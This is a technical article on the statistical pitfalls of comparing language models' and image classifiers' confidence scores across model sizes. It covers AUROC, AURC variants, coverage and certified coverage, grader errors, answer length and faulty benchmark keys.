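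AUROC always rises with accuracy in the table, but it fell from the small model to Large A. The two results are compatible because the table assumes that all questions are equally hard. Benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, so a model's confidence can separate its correct answers from its errors partly by being higher on easy questions. An ideal judge that knows half the answers for certain and guesses at the rest has an accuracy of 75% and an AUROC of 0.83. An ideal judge with d′ = 2 on every question is more accurate, at 84%, but has an AUROC of only 0.80.

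Free-text questions don't fit the two-choice model at all, so the exact figures in the table don't carry over to trivia or code.

The problem affects studies of current language models. Servajean and Servajean (2026) point out in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* that a difference in AUROC between two models may result only from a difference in d′. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks. In one task, models had to decide whether the word "the" was missing from a sentence, and GPT-5's d′ was more than double that of either other model. For an ideal judge, raising d′ from 1 to 2 adds 0.14 to AUROC. They then used a correction called meta-d′ to estimate how much of the available evidence each model's confidence reflected. GPT-5 also scored highest on this measure, but the difference was too small to be conclusive in practice.

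### The dispute in image classification

Researchers in image classification had already argued over whether models can be compared fairly by AUROC. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) took a DenseNet image classifier's predictions for 10,000 test images and made artificial copies of the classifier. For each copy, they kept every confidence score but changed a chosen number of correct predictions to errors, starting with the least confident.

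| Extra errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 0.937 | 0.434 |
| 20 | 95.1% | 0.942 | 0.524 |
| 100 | 94.3% | 0.958 | 0.728 |
| 300 | 92.3% | 0.981 | 0.916 |

The last copy makes all the original's mistakes and 300 more. At any confidence threshold, it answers the same images as the original and gets at least as many wrong, so there is no reason to prefer it. Yet it has the highest AUROC, because each new error ranks below all the remaining correct answers and is therefore easy to spot. This is the reverse of what happened with answer 9 above. Ding and colleagues concluded that AUROCs can be compared fairly only between confidence scores for the same predictions, and recommended AURC for comparing models.

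*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion without an artificial model. Detecting errors means classifying a model's predictions as correct or incorrect, so the labels depend on the model. Two models that misclassify different images have different errors to detect, and their AUROCs are therefore not directly comparable. This objection doesn't apply to detecting images from outside the training data, because every model then has the same images to find. It also doesn't apply when models of several sizes judge one fixed set of answers, as in the experiment by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were the better judges.

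In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Galil and colleagues objected that it is unreasonable to assume a model could change its prediction for an image and keep the same confidence. This is a fair objection to Ding and colleagues' construction, but it doesn't remove the problem with AUROC. The three calibrated models above adjust their confidence fully, and AUROC still falls in one case and rises in the other.

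Galil and colleagues also defended the artificial model's higher score. They argued that if one keeps adding errors until AUROC reaches 1, the resulting model's confidence scores perfectly separate its right and wrong predictions, so its users can act on its confident predictions without risk. But users of the original model can do the same if they set its threshold just above its most confident error. It then answers the same images as the artificial model, all of them correctly. The added errors all lie below that threshold, where they only make the remaining predictions worse. The higher AUROC correctly reflects that the artificial model separates its own right and wrong answers better, but it isn't evidence of a better method for estimating confidence, because the confidence scores didn't change.

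Their empirical argument is stronger. Across 484 classifiers trained to recognise the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03. The model with the highest AUROC was the fourth most accurate. If lower accuracy generally raised AUROC, the correlation should have been clearly negative. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, extended the analysis to 523 classifiers and reported the same correlation.

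However, a correlation near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. The 2022 paper also gives the correlation between AUROC and accuracy within each family of architectures, including these:

| Family | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 20 | 0.95 |
| VGG | 8 | 0.81 |
| XCiT, distilled | 28 | 0.60 |
| EfficientNet | 50 | −0.16 |
| XCiT | 28 | −0.68 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | −0.70 |
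| ResNeXt | 7 | −0.96 |

AUROC improves with accuracy among ViT models but worsens among EfficientNetV2 models, so a study of only one family could support either conclusion. The two XCiT rows make a general rule especially hard to find. They share an architecture but differ in whether the models were distilled, meaning trained to imitate the outputs of another model. With distillation, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC changes from −0.68 to 0.60, and the correlation between parameter count and AUROC changes from −0.79 to 0.35.

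These correlations don't isolate the effect of accuracy either. Models in one family can differ in size, image resolution and training method, and some families contain fewer than ten models. The DenseNet experiment shows that AUROC can rise while a model gets worse, but not how often this happens among real models. The survey of classifiers found no consistent relationship between accuracy and AUROC across architectures, which is evidence against a general bias but doesn't rule out bias when comparing two particular models.

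Galil and colleagues do give one good example of a less accurate model whose higher AUROC is justified. EfficientNet-V2-XL is more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM, but it can't reach 95% accuracy however few images it answers. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeds 95% whenever it answers fewer than half of them. A user who needs 95% accuracy should therefore choose ViT-B/32-SAM, the model with the higher AUROC.

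*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* found that models with high accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, didn't always give reliable uncertainty estimates, and that well-calibrated models weren't always good at giving wrong answers lower confidence than correct ones.

### Sampling error when mistakes are rare

A more accurate model also leaves fewer errors to calculate AUROC from. At 95% accuracy, a test of 200 questions yields only ten incorrect answers. They form 1,900 pairs with the 190 correct ones, but every pair involves one of the same ten errors, so AUROC drops sharply if two of them happen to have unusually high confidence.

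Hanley and McNeil published a widely used formula for the standard error (SE) in 1982. For an AUROC of A, with n_e incorrect and n_c correct answers,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n_e − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (n_c − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (n_e × n_c)

Q1 is the chance that two random incorrect answers both have lower confidence than one random correct answer. Q2 is the chance that one random incorrect answer has lower confidence than two random correct answers. The formula approximates these as Q1 = A / (2 − A) and Q2 = 2A² / (1 + A).

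Those approximations assume a particular shape for the distributions of confidence, and they treat the two groups differently. The version above makes errors the "positive" class, the thing to detect. Making correct answers the positive class swaps n_e and n_c, which matters when one group is small. With 200 questions and a true AUROC of 0.8, the two versions give:

| Accuracy | Incorrect answers | SE, errors as positives | SE, correct answers as positives |
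|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 70% | 60 | 0.037 | 0.031 |
| 80% | 40 | 0.044 | 0.033 |
| 90% | 20 | 0.061 | 0.042 |
| 95% | 10 | 0.085 | 0.055 |

At 95% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval around an AUROC of 0.8 runs from about 0.63 to 0.97 in the first version and from 0.69 to 0.91 in the second. Both intervals are wider than most of the differences between model sizes that studies report. Matching the precision at 50% accuracy would take about 1,500 questions in the first version. Very weak models have the same problem, because a model that gets 5% of 200 questions right has only ten correct answers.

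The largest model in a comparison is usually the most accurate, so it has the fewest wrong answers and often the least certain AUROC. Shen's test of 1,271 science questions is much larger than 200, but the 14B Qwen model got only about 104 of them wrong. The first version of the formula gives a standard error of about 0.030 for its AUROC of 0.655 and about 0.025 for the 7B model's 0.579. If we treat the two AUROCs as independent, the increase of 0.076 is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The formula probably overstates the uncertainty here, because it assumes there are no ties and stated confidences contain many. A safer method is to resample the questions thousands of times and recalculate both AUROCs on each resample, which accounts for ties and for both models having answered the same questions.

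Servajean and Servajean avoided the problem by using 10,000 to 20,000 trials per task. At 84% accuracy, 10,000 questions give AUROC a standard error of about 0.007. Few language model benchmarks are that large. When only ten answers are marked incorrect, one correct answer marked wrong by mistake accounts for a tenth of the pairs of correct and incorrect answers that AUROC compares.

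## How selective-prediction scores change when accuracy rises

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted answers as answers are accepted one at a time, from most to least confident. AURC is the average of the error rates at each step.

The ten answers scored by hand include ties, so their AURC depends on how tied answers are ordered. If the order is random, the expected risk is 25% for each of the first four answers, because one of the four at 0.9 is wrong. It rises through 30%, 33%, 36% and 37.5% as the answers at 0.6 are added, then to 44% and 50% with the last two. The average of these ten risks, the AURC, is 0.331. Putting the correct answers first within each tie would give 0.222, and putting the incorrect ones first would give 0.473. Stated confidences contain many ties, so if a program leaves tied answers in file order, the AURC can depend heavily on how the file was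 sorted.

### Useless and perfect confidence

If confidence carries no information about correctness, the accepted answers are a random sample of all answers. Risk then equals the model's overall error rate, e, at every coverage, so AURC = e.

With perfect ranking, every correct answer comes before every incorrect one. Risk is zero until coverage reaches 1 − e. At a higher coverage c, the accepted answers include c − (1 − e) wrong ones, so risk is 1 − (1 − e)/c. The area under that part of the curve is

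AURC of perfect ranking ≈ e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e)

*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) derives this formula and checks it on 10,000 images, where the formula gives 0.04800 and an exact sum gives 0.04802.

Both limits depend on the error rate, and this causes trouble when two models differ in accuracy:

| Error rate | Confidence | AURC |
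|---|---|---|
| 40% | perfect ranking | 0.094 |
| 10% | random | 0.100 |

Two models can have almost the same area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) even if one model's confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones and the other's is random. If the error rate fell from 40% to 10% as model size increased, AURC would improve from 0.40 to 0.10 even if confidence were random at every size.

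Some studies plot accuracy instead of risk and call the area AURAC, which equals 1 − AURC. Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, report AURAC for a confidence score computed from a model's raw token scores. For the 4B Gemma 4 model, AUROC is about 0.73 on conversational questions (CoQA) and 0.74 on questions about medical records (emrQA), but AURAC is about 0.49 and 0.75. The AURAC gap between the two datasets probably comes mostly from accuracy. From 4B to 26B to 31B, AURAC rises on CoQA (0.488, 0.699, 0.721) and falls on emrQA (0.764, 0.722, 0.710), but we can't tell from these numbers alone whether the confidence score got better or worse on either dataset. Zhu and colleagues mainly use AURAC to compare scoring methods on the same model, which avoids this problem.

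### Attempts to take accuracy out

Geifman and colleagues proposed excess AURC to address this problem. It subtracts the AURC of perfect ranking at the same error rate. The 40%-error model above now scores 0 and the 10%-error model 0.095, which puts them in the right order. But if both models had random confidence, the more accurate one would still get a much better score. Excess AURC for random confidence at error rate e is −(1 − e) ln(1 − e), which is 0.306 at 40% errors and 0.095 at 10%.

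The direction of this bias also depends on accuracy. For random confidence, excess AURC peaks at 0.368 when 63% of answers are wrong. When 95% are wrong it is 0.150, about the same as when 16% are wrong. So on a very hard benchmark, excess AURC can get worse as models become more accurate, even if the quality of their confidence doesn't change.

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, go a step further and divide excess AURC by its value for random confidence:

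NAURC = (AURC − AURC of perfect ranking) / (e − AURC of perfect ranking)

Perfect ranking now scores 0 and random confidence scores 1 at any accuracy. Accuracy still affects the scores in between, as the table further down shows.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, also object to the weight AURC puts on confident errors. An error near the top of the confidence ranking counts towards the risk at almost every coverage, and it counts most when few answers have been accepted. Among 1,000 answers ranked by confidence, an error in first place adds about eleven times as much to AURC as an error in the middle. In one comparison of two image-classification systems, the system with higher accuracy and AUROC had the worse AURC because of a handful of very confident errors out of 446. The images in those cases were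 ambiguous or mislabelled.

Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by all questions, not just the accepted ones. Risk then means the chance that a random question gets a wrong answer that passes the threshold, and an error in first place counts only twice as much as one in the middle. With accuracy a,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

With perfect ranking, only the last term remains. AUGRC is 0.080 for the 40%-error model with perfect ranking and 0.050 for the 10%-error model with random confidence, so accuracy affects the score. Traub and colleagues want accuracy to count, since a system can avoid undetected errors either by making fewer errors or by catching more of them.

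Subtracting the last term leaves (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a), which still depends on accuracy. With random confidence, it is 0.120 at a 40% error rate and 0.045 at 10%. Dividing this result by the difference between the random and perfect scores gives 2(1 − AUROC). Fully normalised AUGRC is therefore AUROC on another scale, and it has the same problems as AUROC when models make different errors.

The rows compare the scores on a large hypothetical test set in which only accuracy changes. Confidence on correct and incorrect answers is distributed as in the ten-answer example, so AUROC is 0.78 in every row.

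| Accuracy | AURC | Excess AURC | NAURC | AUGRC | Coverage at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.533 | 0.195 | 0.54 | 0.291 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.319 | 0.166 | 0.48 | 0.180 | 0% |
| 60% | 0.233 | 0.140 | 0.46 | 0.133 | 44% |
| 80% | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.42 | 0.055 | 100% |

NAURC changes least, but it still improves by more than a fifth. This complicates a result from Cattelan and Silva, who tested 84 image classifiers and tuned each one's confidence score on a separate set of images. NAURC still improved with accuracy after tuning, which they interpreted to mean that more accurate models are better at predicting their own failures. That may be partly true, but NAURC would improve somewhat even if every model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones equally well.

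Removing accuracy from a score can also make a worse classifier look better. In the DenseNet experiment by Ding and colleagues, a copy of the classifier that made 300 extra errors had a better AUROC than the original. From their published figures, the copy also has a better excess AURC (0.0030 against 0.0033) and a better NAURC (0.041 against 0.071). Raw AURC and AUGRC, which include accuracy, are both worse for the copy, with AURC rising from 0.0044 to 0.0061.

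### Coverage at a fixed error limit

Coverage at a fixed error limit changes even more abruptly with accuracy than AURC does. If the limit is 20% and confidence is random, a model with 79% accuracy can't meet the limit by discarding answers, except by luck in a small sample, so its coverage is about zero. At 80% accuracy, it can answer every question, so its coverage is 100%.

Seifi and colleagues report higher coverage on an easier benchmark despite a lower AUROC. Their twelve multimodal models average 84.9% accuracy on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test. Stated confidence has a mean AUROC of only 0.58 there, but mean coverage at 20% risk is 0.90. On the harder MMMU test, where mean accuracy is 45.8%, a score based on the model's least certain token has a mean AUROC of 0.72, but coverage is 0.15.

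Across all the benchmarks, too, coverage varies much more between models than AUROC does. Two of the size ladders, averaged over three confidence scores, look like this:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Coverage at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 2B | 57.8% | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 67.4% | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 70.7% | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 48.0% | 0.67 | 0.20 |
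| Qwen2-VL 7B | 61.2% | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 67.7% | 0.75 | 0.58 |

InternVL3.5 gains 25 points of coverage from 2B to 38B with almost no change in AUROC. Across all twelve models, coverage correlates at 0.94 with accuracy and 0.72 with AUROC. Discrimination also affects coverage, which is easiest to see among models of similar accuracy. Qwen3-VL 32B, InternVL3.5 8B and Qwen2-VL 72B are all between 67% and 69% accurate. Their AUROCs are 0.69, 0.72 and 0.75, and their coverages rise in the same order, at 0.48, 0.52 and 0.58.

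Ding and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two models have the same accuracy, one has a better ROC curve (the curve whose area is AUROC) at every point exactly when it has a better risk-coverage curve at every point. If the curves cross, the theorem doesn't apply, and AUROC and AURC can still rank the models differently.

Seifi and colleagues also changed accuracy without changing the models, by removing the answer options from ScienceQA and MMMU so that the models had to write the answers themselves. Accuracy fell from 65% to 36%, and coverage fell sharply for every method, but the AUROCs of the three leading methods rose from 0.73–0.76 to 0.79–0.81. Judged by coverage alone, the models would seem to have lost most of their ability to recognise errors.

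One possible fix is to divide coverage by the maximum that accuracy allows. A model with accuracy a and perfect ranking can answer every question it gets right, plus as many wrong ones as the error limit r permits, so its coverage is a/(1 − r), capped at 1. Seifi and colleagues calculate these ceilings as 0.78 for short answers, 0.86 for sentences and 0.70 for long answers. The best methods reached 0.51, 0.65 and 0.36. The ratio shows how much coverage could gain from better ranking, but it still depends on accuracy. In the table with a constant AUROC of 0.78, coverage is 0% of the ceiling at 50% accuracy, 59% at 60% and 100% at 80%.

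### Certified coverage

A threshold that keeps errors below 20% on a test set may not do so on new questions. Shen therefore requires a statistical guarantee before a model may answer on its own. The procedure uses 200 graded questions per task:

1. For each possible threshold, count the accepted answers and the errors among them.
2. Calculate the highest true error rate that is reasonably compatible with those counts, using an exact binomial limit (the Clopper–Pearson bound).
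3. Make that limit stricter to allow for having tried many thresholds, so that the overall chance of a false guarantee is at most 5%.
4. Choose the lowest threshold whose limit is no higher than 20%. If there is none, the model must pass every question to a person.

The guarantee assumes that new questions resemble the 200. Of 22 combinations of model and task, three passed:

| Model and task | Accuracy | AUROC | Certified coverage | Error rate among answers |
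|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC | 87.9% | 0.579 | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.655 | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.629 | 43.6% | 14.2% |

The error limit allows the 7B model to answer 93.3% of the ARC science questions, although its confidence is not much better than chance at finding errors. Answering every question would have given it a 12.1% error rate, and discarding its least confident answers lowered that by only 1.3 points. The 14B model's confidence reduced its error rate on ARC by even less. TruthfulQA was the only benchmark where a model needed its confidence to get under the limit, because answering every question there would have given a 21.5% error rate.

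But high accuracy didn't guarantee a certificate. Gemma 3 12B got none on ARC, although its accuracy of 89.2% was slightly higher than the 7B Qwen model's. Its AUROC was 0.509, so discarding answers could hardly lower its error rate, and it had to qualify on accuracy alone. With about twenty possible thresholds, as is typical in the study, a model that answers all 200 questions can make at most 24 errors and still get a certificate. Gemma's test accuracy implies about 22 errors on average, so a slightly unlucky sample of questions could explain why it didn't get one.

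No model passed at a 10% limit. Under the same assumptions, passing would require at most eight errors in 200 questions, or at least 96% accuracy, unless abstaining on low-confidence answers removed many of the errors. How certified coverage changes with model size therefore depends on accuracy, discrimination and the number of graded questions. With only 200 questions, certified coverage can jump from zero to nearly 100% between two neighbouring sizes.

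### When the raw score is the right one

Someone choosing a system to deploy usually wants a score that includes accuracy, and Ding et al. and Traub et al. defend combined scores for this reason. Raw AURC and coverage are misleading only when someone presents them as measures of self-knowledge.

A buyer still has to choose which raw score to use, because AURC averages over levels of coverage that may never be used. Of the two models with AURCs of 0.094 and 0.100, the 40%-error model suits a help desk with enough staff to handle 40% of questions, because it can answer the other 60% without a mistake. If staff can handle only 10%, that model gets 33% of the questions it answers wrong, and the 10%-error model is far better. Their risk-coverage curves cross at 67% coverage. Galil and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models by their coverage at the required accuracy when an application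 sets one, or by the area under the relevant part of the curve when it sets a range of coverage.

The confidence score also needs tuning before models are compared. With its original score, the image classifier EfficientNet-V2-XL couldn't reach 95% accuracy at any coverage. Cattelan and Silva subtracted the mean from its raw class scores, divided them by a measure of their overall size and used the largest result as confidence. The model then reached 98% accuracy while answering 55.3% of images. ViT-B/32-SAM, a less accurate model that had looked safer before the tuning, could answer 36.2% at that accuracy.

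This tuning needed fewer than 500 labelled images to get close to its best performance. After Cattelan and Silva tuned all 84 classifiers, ranking them by AURC gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

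## Checking the grader before comparing models

All the scores so far rely on the grader's marks, and mistaken marks can distort a strong model's AUROC much more than a weak model's. Suppose a grader never accepts a wrong answer but rejects 5% of correct ones at random, perhaps over unusual formatting. For a model that gets 500 of 1,000 questions right, the grader adds 25 false errors to 500 real ones, but for a model that gets 950 right, it adds about 48 to only 50 real ones.

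With true accuracy a and a share f of correct answers rejected, the share of marked errors that are false is

π = fa / (1 − a + fa)

To see what this does to AUROC, draw one answer marked correct and one marked incorrect. With probability 1 − π the second is a real error, and the first has higher confidence with probability A, the true AUROC. With probability π both answers are correct, and because the rejections are random, either is equally likely to have the higher confidence. So

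observed AUROC = (1 − π)A + 0.5π

For a true AUROC of 0.85 and a 5% rejection rate:

| True accuracy | False share of marked errors | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.83 |
| 70% | 10% | 0.81 |
| 80% | 17% | 0.79 |
| 90% | 31% | 0.74 |
| 95% | 49% | 0.68 |

Confidence is equally good in every row, but a plot against model size would show it getting steadily worse.

A lenient grader has the opposite effect. If it accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects no correct ones, observed AUROC is 0.74 at 10% accuracy and 0.85 at 90%, so confidence seems to improve with size. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive a formula for random mistakes of both kinds. With ρ as the share of answers marked correct that are really wrong, it simplifies to

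observed AUROC − 0.5 = (A − 0.5)(1 − π − ρ)

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that leaves out accuracy: A(1 − 2p) + p, where p is the chance that any mark is wrong. It agrees with the formula that includes accuracy when half of the answers are correct. In that case, with p = 5%, both turn 0.85 into 0.815, but at 95% accuracy the true result is 0.67. The simpler formula is harmless for ranking several confidence scores on one model, since random marking mistakes shrink the differences between their A values by the same factor. In a comparison of model sizes, it would hide how the effect of those mistakes changes with accuracy.

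### How often graders reject correct answers

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, used an exact-match grader on 100 trivia questions and then checked every marked error by hand. DeepSeek Flash had 14 marked errors, of which four were correct answers and one was disputed. Claude Sonnet 5 had 12, of which three were correct and one was disputed. In one case the grader treated "Hazell" and "James Hazell" as different answers. The grader rejected only about 4% of DeepSeek's correct answers, but these made up 29% of the model's marked errors. Meyer and colleagues point out that a confident correct answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence. They checked only the marked errors, so any wrong answers that the grader accepted still count as correct.

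Rule-based maths graders can be much stricter. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three of them on answers from a 32B reasoning model. Over 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers. They rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, because those models solve problems whose answers are harder for fixed rules to recognise. With such graders, the false decline in AUROC would be steeper than in the table, which holds the rejection rate at 5%.

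A real grader's rejections of correct answers may also depend on the question. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grader errors, including one of a grader that worked without an answer key. That grader rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter. It also caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one.

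If a model is less confident on hard questions, a grader like this mostly creates false errors on answers given with low confidence. These look like errors the model was rightly unsure about, so observed AUROC falls by less than the formula predicts and can exceed the true value. Santilli and colleagues show that grading mistakes inflate AUROC when they favour confident answers and deflate it when they favour unconfident ones.

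### A trend that came mostly from the grader

Jon-Paul Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* is an unusually clear example because Cacioli found the grading fault and published the results from before and after correcting it. The study tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, another factual test. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures, which control how randomly it picks tokens, giving 224,000 answers. Confidence was the average log-probability of an answer's tokens. Cacioli measured the quality of that confidence by normalised metacognitive information, the share of the uncertainty about an answer's correctness that confidence removes.

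The first grader accepted an answer if it matched a listed answer exactly or resembled one closely, character by character. It often rejected answers that gave the right name inside a longer sentence. Compared with 1,200 human grades, it missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Cacioli added a rule that accepts any answer containing a listed answer as an unbroken run of words. This raised agreement with the human grades from 0.76 to 0.86 but produced a 1.4% false-positive rate.

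These are the TriviaQA results at temperature 1, before and after the correction:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Base | 42.8% → 47.8% | 0.839 → 0.847 | 0.292 → 0.300 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 42.7% → 56.0% | 0.855 → 0.792 | 0.328 → 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.3% → 58.4% | 0.831 → 0.833 | 0.276 → 0.263 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 60.0% → 62.7% | 0.747 → 0.760 | 0.143 → 0.151 |

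Before the correction, ranking the models by information exactly reversed their ranking by accuracy (a correlation of −1.00), which suggested that the models that knew more were worse at recognising their errors. After the correction, the correlation was −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on Natural Questions. Even −0.80 is weak evidence with only four models, because a random ordering would give a correlation at least that negative one time in six.

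Most of the change came from Mistral, the most verbose model. Judging by the corrected marks, the first grader had rejected 24% of Mistral's correct TriviaQA answers but only 4% of Gemma's. Correcting the marks lowered Mistral's AUROC from 0.855 to 0.792. Correcting random rejections would have raised it, so the wrongly rejected answers must have tended to have low confidence. Counting them as errors had inflated Mistral's AUROC.

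The selective prediction results held after the grading was corrected. When each model answers only the half of the questions it is most confident about, accuracy rises by 26.3 percentage points for the base Llama model, 24.4 for the instruction-tuned one and 17.4 for Gemma. Ranking all four models by this gain now gives the same order as ranking them by information, whereas the correlation was 0.80 before the correction. Confidence is now least informative on science and technology questions for every model, whereas Gemma's was previously least informative on geography. Raising the temperature still lowers accuracy while barely changing information in three of the four models.

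A few statements in the revised paper don't fit the new numbers. Cacioli still calls Gemma's confidence the least informative on both datasets, but Mistral has the lowest value on Natural Questions in the corrected table, 0.085 against Gemma's 0.108. Cacioli also writes that Mistral gains most from abstaining, which can't be true if the gains follow the information ranking.

Cacioli also warns that the corrected values aren't final. A further check of 630 answers from seven models found that 18.4% of the answers the new grader still rejected were correct. This share varied 2.4-fold between models, enough to affect comparisons between them. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) gives a formula for calculating the true AUROC from the observed one. Suppose two models both have an observed AUROC of 0.80, but 10% of the answers marked wrong are actually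 correct for one model and 24% for the other. If the grader's mistakes are random, the true values are 0.83 and 0.89. Mistral's results show why a researcher can't just assume the mistakes are random and apply the formula.

### Answer length

Answer length affects many confidence scores and many graders. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it tends to fall with every extra token. ROUGE-L, a common way to grade free text, also penalises extra words. It finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, then combines precision, the share of the answer's words in that sequence, with recall, the share of the reference's words in it.

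If the reference is "Jefferson", the answer "The third president was Thomas Jefferson" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/6. The score is their harmonic mean, 2 × (1/6) / (7/6) = 0.29. Several studies mark anything below 0.5 as incorrect. A long correct answer can therefore be marked incorrect and also get low confidence, in which case the study counts it as an error that the confidence score detected.

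Santilli and colleagues tested seven graders with eight confidence methods and four models of about 7B parameters. Answer length alone did about as well as proper confidence scores when the graders used word overlap or text similarity, but it came last when language models graded the answers. The language model graders also agreed best with people on 450 hand-graded answers. Even these graders can share a bias with the confidence score, especially if the same model produces both.

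A multiple-choice grader can also penalise long answers. The one in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) originally took the last option mentioned in a response as the model's answer. If a model gave its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the grader recorded one of those options instead. On one test this gave a fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 percentage points.

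Length can predict errors even when the grader is sound. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens that three reasoning models generated, including their written reasoning, and treated a higher count as lower confidence. Averaged over four benchmarks, AUROC was 70.1% for Gemma 4, 67.7% for Qwen3.5 and 67.8% for Magistral 1.1. On average, token count scored 68.6%, slightly better than the 67.8% for semantic entropy, which samples ten answers and groups them by meaning. Incorrect responses were typically longer on all four benchmarks, so a user could reasonably treat a long response as a warning.

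To test what other scores add beyond response length, Braun and colleagues sorted each model's responses to each benchmark into ten bins by token count, then averaged the AUROC within each bin, weighted by bin size. The AUROC for length alone fell to about 52%, close to chance. TokUR, a score based on small random changes to the model's weights, fell from 69.6% to 60.2%, while semantic entropy lost less than two points. A study of model size should report AUROC both with and without this binning, since a larger model's apparent advantage may come from a closer link between length and errors.

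They also inserted long counting sequences into Gemma 4's reasoning on 24 easy questions, keeping its answers fixed. Scores summed over tokens rose with the added text, while scores averaged over tokens moved towards the value for the counting text. Raw values of these scores are therefore hard to compare between models that write different amounts.

### Wrong answer keys and faulty questions

Even a perfect grader gives wrong marks if the answer key is wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 308 apparent errors on six physics benchmarks. They attributed 194 to faulty questions or keys, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. On one benchmark, PRISM-Physics, none of the 74 marked errors was real. An AUROC based on those 74 would not measure how well the model recognises its own errors.

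For four of the benchmarks, the physicists examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. Faulty questions are more likely to be failed every time, so false errors are probably less common in an ordinary run than in this sample. The corrected scores are also unsuitable for comparing models, because every question removed was one that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. After the physicists removed faulty questions from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy rose by 31 points, while the much weaker Qwen3.8-27B gained 15. Strong models may well lose more to bad questions, but the selection rule also favors GPT-5.6-Sol in this comparison.

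In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks using the answers of 114 models. Stronger models usually match the answer key more often than weaker ones, but on a mislabelled question they tend to match it less often. For each question, the researchers fitted two curves for agreement with the key, one rising towards 100% for the strongest models and one falling towards zero. They flagged the question if the falling curve fitted better. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the others.

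These figures rely on GPT-5.4's summary of several strong models' judgments. Strong models helped both to flag the questions and to check the flags, so a mistake they share could be counted as a wrong label. If the method is broadly right, though, wrong labels distort results most for the largest models in a comparison.

### Auditing the marks

One way to avoid these problems is to use tasks with answers that a program can check exactly, as *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) does with generated questions. For ordinary free-text questions, Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend calculating AUROC separately with several model graders and averaging the results. Using four graders roughly halved the standard deviation of the result, which could reach 0.04 with one. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the graders share, so a study of model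 size also needs a check by hand:

1. **Sample each model separately.** Divide its answers by mark and by low, medium or high confidence, then draw the same number from each of the six groups. Take every answer from a group that is too small. For *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), one of the researchers checked equal numbers of answers marked correct and incorrect and agreed with the grader on 342 of 348. The six disagreements were evenly split between answers that the grader had wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected.
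2. **Grade without seeing the original marks.** Hide the confidence scores and model names too. In an audit for *MIRROR* (2026), a researcher who couldn't see the automated labels disagreed with 42 of 420. Several people should grade part of the sample, because human grades vary as well: five people who labelled 600 of the study's items agreed unanimously on only 85.5%.
3. **Record faulty questions separately.** Remove them for every model, including models whose answers happened to match the key.
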